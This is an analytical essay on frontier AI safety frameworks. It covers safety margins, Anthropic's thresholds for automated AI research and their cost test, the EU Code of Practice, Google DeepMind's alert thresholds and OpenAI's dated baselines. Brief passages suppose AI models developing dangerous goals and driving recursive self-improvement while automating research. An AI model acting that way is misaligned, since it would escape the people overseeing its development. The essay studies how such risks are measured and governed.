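Finally, the growth rate may change. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic illustrates as annual growth rising from 9-fold to 81-fold. A sixfold margin would then last 4.9 months instead of 9.8. An assessor who sets the margin from past growth also treats the growth rate as fixed, and would be most wrong when AI begins to speed up its own development.

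### Immature science as a reason to have no margin

Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it made the 2024 change because it had found that specific methods can go out of date as research advances. It still hoped to have a precise buffer one day, but wrote that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

Anthropic was right not to keep the sixfold figure for its safety buffer. The figure relied on one guess about how test scores relate to effective compute and another about how effective compute relates to danger. Holding both at their 2023 values while training methods changed would have been the kind of fixed assumption the buffer was supposed to correct. The figure also looked more exact than it was, and readers could easily have taken it for a measurement.

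But uncertainty about the right margin is a poor reason to have none. An assessor who leaves no margin is in effect assuming that nothing will improve before the next assessment, and nobody in the dispute over algorithmic progress believes that. Suppose an assessor has to cover seven months and thinks annual growth of 9, 15 or 30 times is equally likely. The right margin is then 3.6, 4.9 or 7.3 times. If a margin that is too small does as much harm as one that is too large by the same proportion, the middle value is best. If a margin that is too small does more than twice as much harm, the largest value is best. Assuming zero progress is best only if a margin that is too small does no harm. Greater uncertainty about fast progress would usually lead a cautious assessor to choose a larger margin.

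The example assumes that assessors can tell how far a model is from a threshold, and by 2026 Anthropic doubted that they could. When it introduced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it could not establish whether they had passed them. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

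This is a much better objection than the one from 2024. If nobody can say where a threshold lies, there is little point in promising to stay a factor of six below it. However, Anthropic had already found a reasonable way to act without knowing. In May 2025 it switched on stronger safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution, without having shown that the models were dangerous. Under its rules at the time, a model counted as above a threshold unless staff could show that it was safely below. This rule provides a margin without a number, because the safeguards take effect once staff can no longer be confident that a model is below the threshold, which is normally some time before anyone can prove it is dangerous. It also relies much less on the science of evaluation than a sixfold buffer does.

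So the state of the science justified dropping the figure in 2024, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the rest in 2026. Its other reasons in 2026 were political and commercial. Governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A safety margin strengthens that reason, because it triggers those measures while the danger is still doubtful.

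This is a good argument against attaching burdensome consequences to an uncertain margin, but a weaker one against publishing the margin. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when a model crosses a threshold, so it now has less to lose by estimating how close its models are to one and how long they might take to reach it. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably partly because it added transparency, though they note that the company still largely reports on itself. The informal forecasts would have fitted well into the new reports. In 2025 Anthropic still intended to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk. If it had published a series of forecasts, outsiders could have checked whether it was succeeding.

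### Margins without a number in the EU Code and at Google DeepMind

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) still calls for a safety margin, although the science is immature. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories sort each serious risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and must include an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives no figure for the margin but lists what it should allow for, including users getting around safeguards and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A developer whose earlier assessments had gone out of date quickly would therefore have grounds for a larger margin. Using past accuracy to set the margin is sensible when theory can't supply a figure, but it requires a record of past errors that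 few developers have yet built up.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This is more demanding than Anthropic's old informal forecasts, which extended only to the next round of tests.

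For each model, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision to accept the risks. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined the justification. The Code's examples of what could do so include new tools or more computing power for the model, a serious incident with a similar model, and better evaluation methods. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

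One exemption from the six-month rule brings back the assumption that attackers and defences stay the same. A developer can skip the regular update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even though attackers may have learned to use the model better or defences may have weakened. The general duty to update, like Anthropic's promise to report deviations, covers only what the developer notices. A compulsory review every six months would require someone to check for such changes.

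Anthropic has signed the EU's Code, which requires a safety margin, though Anthropic's own policy no longer does. Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements through other documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only in some circumstances. The public may therefore learn less about these margins than it could about the sixfold buffer.

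Google DeepMind builds its safety margin into its "early warning evaluations." In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version described an "alert threshold" for each set of tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round. Google can test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up, which largely answers Anthropic's complaint that fixed methods go out of date.

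The system has produced at least one early warning. In 2025, Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards, without claiming to know how many times more effective compute reaching the level would take.

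An adjustable margin is also harder to check from outside. Google decides where to put the alert threshold and when to move it, and a company under commercial pressure could move it closer to the danger. By contrast, anyone with an estimate of yearly growth could work out that Anthropic's sixfold buffer would last about eight months, and could object if the next test came later.

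## Anthropic's cost test for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a price, so a model that misses it could meet it a few months later, without having changed, if its price falls. The threshold is met when AI systems could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large team of top researchers. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic guessed that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world. It thought the value at stake could be several times greater than in any of its other threat models, partly because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other risks.

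### The two routes in the current policy

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could take over the work of its whole research staff, both scientists and engineers, at "competitive costs", meaning no more than five times what the people cost. It will also do so if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

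The second situation has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

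If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on it whose public version was too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

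Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since introducing it.

| Policy version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
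| April 2026 (3.1) | Replacing all researchers within five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without AI's help |
| July 2026 (3.4) | The same replacement test, or doubling both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest earlier rate |

In the February version, Anthropic compared future progress with progress over a fixed historical period, 2018 to 2024, and set no limit on cost. In April, it added the cost limit and replaced the historical period with the rate at which AI would be improving without AI's help, a rate nobody can observe. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to reflect what it had meant all along.

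### A price without a date

Anthropic gives no date for the prices in version 3.1, which introduced the cost limit, or in version 3.4. It seems to imply that it will use the prices on the day it makes the judgement, but doesn't state this. It also doesn't specify whether the model's cost is what Anthropic pays to run it or what it charges customers. For human researchers, it doesn't specify whether the cost includes only their pay or also the computing power they use for experiments.

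Suppose a system can do the whole job but costs k times as much as the people it would replace, and its cost falls by a factor f each year. It will meet the cost limit after

t = ln(k/5) ÷ ln f years.

A system that costs 40 times its human equivalent must therefore become eight times cheaper. The table shows how long that takes at different rates of cost decline, and gives the same calculation for cheaper and more expensive systems.

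| Yearly fall in cost | Starting at 10 times human cost | At 40 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 23 months | 33 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 6 months | 9 months |

If costs fall 10-fold a year, a system that starts at ten times human cost reaches the limit of five times in under four months, well within the six months that can separate two Risk Reports. A reader may have to rely on a description that is up to seven months old. In that time, a system could drop to five times human cost from 13 times if costs fall 5-fold a year, from 19 times if they fall 10-fold, and from 49 times if they fall 50-fold. Anthropic could correctly report that such a system was too expensive to count, and the system could meet the cost limit before the next report appeared.

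Off-cycle updates might not help here, because Anthropic has to issue one only for a more capable or more dangerous model. If Anthropic analysed a model in March and made it eight times cheaper by October, the change would not clearly require an update.

A cost limit makes sense because a system that could do all of Anthropic's research at a thousand times the cost would change very little, since nobody could afford to run much of it. If Anthropic ran an expensive system anyway and progress doubled, the second route would apply. The second route also refers to progress that Anthropic expects, so staff could consider an upcoming fall in price under it. They have no instruction to do this under the first route.

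The limit also makes no difference yet, because no Anthropic model has the required ability at any price the company has tested. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded in August that its models could not fully substitute for its researchers. Part of the evidence came from CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff, and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

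However, ability and cost are hard to separate, since a model can often solve more problems if it runs for longer or makes more attempts. As an invented example, suppose a researcher costs Anthropic $1 million a year. The policy would then allow a replacement to cost $5 million a year, or about $20,000 per working day. A model given $200 of computing for a day's work could fail, even though it might have succeeded with more computing that was still within the limit. A fair test of the first route would need a budget close to the limit, and testers would need to repeat it as computing got cheaper.

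### Whether prices are really falling

AI developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. The price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises. If the price per token halves but a newer model uses three times as many tokens on a task, the task costs 50% more. The policy's cost limit concerns the work of whole research teams, so the cost per task matters much more than the price per token.

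Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level, with a median of 50-fold. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, later looked at the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also reflects how many tokens a model uses. They found that this cost was falling five- to ten-fold a year for a given level of performance. Their estimate is the better guide to the cost limit, and it suggests that the 50-fold row of the table is an extreme case.

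Even a fivefold to tenfold yearly fall may be too fast for Anthropic's own costs. Some of the fall in market prices comes from competition, which reduces developers' profit margins but not what they pay to run a model. The MIT group attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Cheaper hardware would also lower Anthropic's running costs, so the relevant rate is probably between threefold and tenfold a year.

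These figures measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper. The newest abilities are often more expensive than the ones they replace, and the MIT group noted that much recent progress on benchmarks depended on more expensive models. Anthropic's September release of Claude Fable 5.1 fits this pattern. Anthropic reported that the model scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 24.7% for Fable 5, but R&D World reported that the gains "come at a cost in tokens".

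The two trends are compatible. The first system that can do all of a researcher's work might well be very expensive, because developers will have used every costly technique available to build it. Its cost could then fall quickly as they learned to do the same thing more efficiently. The rising cost of the best models affects the starting point in the table, while the falling cost of fixed performance affects how long a system takes to pass the test. An assessor who looked only at the first trend might conclude that automated research was becoming less affordable when it was about to become affordable.

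All of this relies on benchmarks, which are mostly short tasks with clear answers. No system can yet do months of open-ended research unaided, so nobody has a record of what that costs. Developers can also train small, cheap models to do well on popular tests without matching a larger model's ability elsewhere, which would make costs appear to fall faster than they do for real research.

Computing could also become scarce. If its price doubled, a system at four times human cost would rise to eight times, and it would be unclear whether Anthropic still considered the threshold crossed. Pay matters too, because doubling researchers' salaries brings a system as close to the limit as halving its price. But if costs keep falling at close to their recent rate, holding the price fixed makes the threshold look further away than it is, by a year or two for a system at 40 times human cost.

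### The survey behind the February rating

Anthropic's tests of research ability had largely stopped being useful by February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, Anthropic had decided it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher if the model scored below 0.6. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met this standard. Staff thought it could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the information about the organisation needed to set priorities.

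The question looked ahead, which is unusual in these assessments. Respondents had to imagine better software around the same model. But the next Risk Report came about six months later, so even a perfectly accurate survey would have covered only half of that period.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. That difference is crucial for judging a risk that Anthropic went on to call "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in a percentage.

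Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted each of them and reported that they had either had a different or easier standard in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

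The survey's title and wording could also have nudged staff towards low answers. The key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Based on its earlier experiments, METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its best-known trial, from 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. They overestimated what AI could do, so the February survey did not necessarily understate it. The survey was too coarse to support a confident answer either way.

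METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on several months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Most of those months came after Anthropic had published its rating. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR says the company made no redactions.)

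METR's most important criticism would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR was uncertain whether that was enough to show low risk. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. A company working this way would fail the replacement test, perhaps for years, because it would still need a few senior researchers. The second route in the current policy exists for such cases, so how Anthropic measures acceleration matters a great deal.

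METR's agreement also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The review appeared on 8 May, a month after Anthropic published its analysis of the much more capable Mythos Preview.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work, but that no system could yet design and develop its own successor without people. By August, according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers thought AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months.

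In September 2026, Anthropic used an index of research automation to estimate that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs outside checking.

The index doesn't show that the February rating was wrong, since Anthropic had released or begun using several stronger models by August. But the February survey was of little use for predicting the situation that summer. If the index is even roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading about a quarter of it in the time between two Risk Reports.

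A share of 26% is still some way short of what either route requires. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require Claude to lead half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the work it leads takes time and somebody has to check it. The share also doesn't show whether Claude is affordable by the policy's standard, because a company in a hurry may pay more for Claude than a human would cost.

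Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up is consistent with this rough calculation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even doubling research speed would not necessarily meet the threshold. Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In the February survey, the median respondent already estimated a productivity gain of 100%, but the company's best estimate, made with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

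### The July ruling on steady progress

Progress can stay steady even as AI does more of the research, if the research is also getting harder. When it revised the policy on 8 July 2026, Anthropic decided that steady progress of this kind would not cross the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than progress would be without advanced AI tools.

Anthropic's reason is that if other factors keep slowing research down as fast as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument for expecting the existing trend to continue. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace, and steady progress is poor evidence of that. Anthropic acknowledges that this has been difficult to define.

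The ruling also has a practical advantage. Outsiders can estimate how fast AI improved in the past, but nobody can observe how fast it would improve without AI's help. When research is getting harder, the past rate is the higher of the two, so it determines the result.

The weak point is the assumption that the two forces will keep cancelling out, which resembles the assumption that defences will improve exactly as fast as attacks become cheaper. An example, again with invented numbers, shows what happens if the two forces stop cancelling out. Suppose normal progress is the ninefold yearly rise in effective compute from Anthropic's illustration, and research has become so much harder that people alone would manage only a threefold rise. This is half the normal rate, because two years of threefold growth make ninefold. AI doubles that rate, so the observed rise is still ninefold. Now suppose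 AI's contribution doubles each year.

| | If research keeps getting harder at the same pace | If it stops getting harder |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Next year | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| The year after | 9-fold | 6,561-fold |

This year looks the same in both columns. The April version required progress to be only double what it would be without AI's help, which is already true this year. It also required that continuing the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, which Anthropic tightened in July to "seems likely to". Under the July version, Anthropic would have to wait for the 81-fold year unless it could predict when research will stop getting harder, because the policy allows it to act on progress that it expects.

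A year's delay would matter because the threshold is meant to give early warning. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's August report as saying that the most acute danger is a thousandfold to ten-billionfold rise in effective compute within a year. Since normal growth is ninefold a year, a thousandfold rise is only about 3.1 times the usual rate of progress, and the threshold is twice the usual rate. In the second column, progress enters the dangerous range the year after it crosses the threshold. The July wording gives one year's notice instead of the two that the April wording could have given.

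The ruling also leaves out dangers that don't depend on acceleration. Anthropic listed one in February: AI models could develop dangerous goals while heavily automating research. And if AI did most of the work needed to keep progress steady, people would understand less about how each new model was made and would find it harder to continue without AI. Anthropic's separate assessment of misaligned models partly covers these dangers, but the extra logging, security and outside review that Anthropic ties to the research threshold would be just as useful at a steady pace.

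The new wording took effect a week before the coverage date of the August report. It probably didn't change the result, because Anthropic believed AI had not yet doubled even the speed of its research. Mowshowitz accepts that a company should sometimes relax its rules when it has good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, particularly when a model may be about to cross a threshold. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change the threshold or find another way around it.

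## OpenAI's 2021 baseline and comparisons with current rivals

Holding an input fixed doesn't always make risk look too low. If assessors compare every new AI model with the tools available in the same past year, they can see the total effect of many small improvements. OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for judging whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. But both companies can also consider what rivals currently offer when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and that comparison can hide these improvements.

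### Baselines with a date

OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. It must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and while developing one that reaches Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

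For self-improvement, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

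The fixed year makes a large difference here. Suppose the speed of this work with AI grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. Comparing each year with the one before will always give a factor of 1.5, well below five, but the speedup relative to 2024 will reach a factor of 5.1 after four years.

Anthropic uses a dated baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

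| Threshold | What the model's help is compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical weapons (High) | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (High) | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (High and Critical) | Research at OpenAI in 2024 |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | No baseline stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023, as an example |

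The choice of baseline year determines how much of the help from earlier AI is counted. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a comparison with 2021 includes nearly everything that chatbots have done for novices, while a comparison with 2023 leaves out whatever GPT-4 could already do. OpenAI's researchers were already using the company's models in 2024, so the self-improvement thresholds measure only what AI has added since then.

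OpenAI doesn't explain either date in the framework or mention them in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The closest it comes to an explanation is in one of the framework's five criteria for which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about without frontier AI, using only existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021"). OpenAI probably chose 2021 to represent the world before useful chatbots.

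This criterion also gives a good reason for a fixed date. If "existing tools" meant today's tools, including other companies' chatbots, a danger would stop being net new once several chatbots could help a novice cause it. OpenAI could then drop it from the list just as it was becoming widespread.

### Whether OpenAI kept the dates

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements, repeats the comparison with 2021 word for word and again gives no reason for it. The document omits the 2024 baseline, and its tiers for loss of control mostly compare models with expert humans instead. However, when it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so it had not withdrawn the 2024 baseline.

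The newer document also uses both dated and undated baselines. For weapons risks, a model belongs in Tier 1 if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, and in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Search engines have gained AI features since 2021, so a model could be little better than today's search engines but much better than the tools of 2021. Such a model would fit the descriptions of both tiers.

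The dates may yet change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new procedures such as safety cases, but the company does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December.

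### Where developers compare themselves with rivals

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria and found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors. The review came out before February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and allowed more such comparisons.

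OpenAI compares a model with rivals' models after classifying it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A model that reaches High compared with 2021 therefore stays High whatever rivals do, but the safeguards it needs can depend on what they do.

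Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition may not demand much. In an invented example, OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 51% and still be more protective, although nearly ten times as many dangerous requests would get through. This might add little harm while anyone OpenAI refused could turn to the rival. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to improve too. But the clause doesn't cover the rival withdrawing its model, which would remove the reason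 for the lower standard.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must still assess the absolute risk of each threat, and has promised to disclose when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

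If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the company's directors, must explicitly approve the Risk Report, along with the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy. OpenAI has no such rule for its own clause, although a board committee oversees management's decisions. But Anthropic doesn't have to stay more protective than the rival it cites.

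OpenAI has since proposed a limit that would move with human ability. In a post of 30 November 2026, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, chief executive Sam Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and wrote that these could rise "as human capabilities grow". If people become more capable mainly by using AI, better AI would itself raise the limit.

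### How small increases add up

Suppose a developer is not allowed to release a model that raises some risk by more than 50%. It releases five models, and each raises the risk by 20% compared with the one before.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Risk, if the first baseline is 1 | Increase over the first baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.44 | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.73 | 73% |
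| 4 | 20% | 2.07 | 107% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.49 | 149% |

An assessor who compares each model with its predecessor finds all five within the limit, but one who uses the original baseline stops the third. By the fifth release, the risk is about 2.5 times its original level, and the fifth model has added about twice as much risk in absolute terms as the first (0.41 against 0.20).

If each release raises the risk by a fraction r, it passes a limit L after

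n = ln(1 + L) ÷ ln(1 + r) releases.

If each release raises the risk by 20%, the third takes the total increase past the 50% limit. If each raises it by only 5%, the ninth does. Five releases that each raised the risk by the full 50% would multiply it by 7.6 without breaking the rule, because the limit applies to each release separately. A developer could also avoid the limit by splitting an improvement that would double the risk into two successive releases that each raise it by about 41%.

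The same thing can happen even if each developer releases only one model. If five companies each release a model that is 20% riskier than the best rival's, each can truthfully claim a modest marginal effect. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls this danger "risk creep". Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification, but this isn't evidence that comparisons with rivals were the cause.

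No developer can measure catastrophic risk precisely enough to apply a 50% limit, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has one. OpenAI's condition is that a change must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. A vague limit probably makes the problem worse, because an assessor can honestly judge every 20% step too small to matter. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They argue that an explicit tolerance gives outsiders a reference point for seeing when standards weaken.

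A comparison with earlier models can be designed to catch small steps that add up. Anthropic's rule for off-cycle updates compares new models with those whose risks the company has already analysed. If Anthropic releases several slightly better models without analysing their risks, the baseline stays the same until the accumulated difference is large enough to require an update. If it analyses each one, even in a system card, the baseline moves forward every time. The rule therefore ensures that Anthropic examines the risk from time to time, but it doesn't limit how far the risk can rise.

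OpenAI will skip the six-monthly update of a model's report under EU rules if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer", a category from the EU's Code of Practice. Small differences between successive models could add up to a large one, unless each model is compared with one that has had a full assessment.

### The case for comparing with rivals

Comparing a model with its rivals can show what a particular decision would change. Suppose the chance of some attack is 1% a year, and a new model would raise it to 1.2%. If a rival is certain to release an equally helpful model two months later, delaying until then would avoid two months of the extra risk, which is 0.2% × 2/12, or about one chance in 3,000. That reduction might not justify refusing help to many legitimate biologists.

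The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed historical standards could also put a more careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to reduce its own absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

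Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no harder or more expensive to put in place. It also promises that, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make a strong case for safety, it will delay its most capable models until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs.

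The argument from rivals depends on the assumption that their releases are unavoidable. That is reasonable for open-weight models already in circulation. It is much weaker for a model that a rival hasn't released yet, because the rival may be hurrying in response to the first company. In the example above, the estimate of one in 3,000 would be too low if the first company's release caused the rival to release its next model sooner.

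Marginal risks also need not add up to the total. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and the risk is 2.5 if either or both are available but 1 if neither is. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model would not lower the risk, but if both withdrew their models, the risk would fall by 60%. Board approval doesn't solve this, because each board decides only for its own company.

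Common rules could solve this problem, and both companies say they want such rules. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. OpenAI, according to RBC-Ukraine, wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially.

### The case for a fixed date

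The strongest reason for a fixed date is that results remain comparable. If a 2025 model and a 2027 model are both tested against the tools of 2021, readers can see how much more the later one helps. The Frontier Model Forum says fixed standards provide consistency and clear benchmarks. A company using a fixed standard also doesn't have to find out what its rivals can do or how well their safeguards work. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information about competitors to know whether its commitments concerning them apply.

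This advantage is smaller when the result is only whether a model passes a threshold. Once every leading model passes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the label no longer distinguishes a model that barely passes from one that is ten times as helpful. A model would reach the Critical threshold if it enabled experts to create novel threats, but not if it only made novices much more likely to succeed with known ones. To show the cumulative change, OpenAI would have to publish how much each model helps, not just its label.

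The conditions of 2021 are also hard to recreate. A control group that uses the internet in 2026 will come across AI summaries in search results and web pages written with AI. Testers would have to block these, and perhaps exclude participants who had learned their biology from a chatbot. Otherwise, the control group will do better than it would have in 2021, and testers will underestimate how much the model helps. If laboratory equipment has become easier to use since 2021, testers must also give both groups the same equipment, or they will overestimate the model's help by crediting it with improvements that came from the equipment.

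A more basic objection is that a fixed baseline can blame a developer for risk that would exist anyway. A small company that releases a model no better than a rival's free one could cross OpenAI's High threshold while adding almost no risk. This is a flaw when judging that company's decision, but not when judging whether society needs better protection against amateur weapon-makers.

### Which question each comparison answers

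In a hypothetical trial, three groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Ten succeed with the tools of 2021, 25 with the best rival model and 30 with the new model. The new model therefore adds 20 successes compared with the 2021 tools and 5 compared with the best rival.

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
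| How much more can novices do than in 2021? | New model against the tools of 2021 | 20 more succeed |
| What does releasing this model change today? | New model against the best rival | 5 more succeed |

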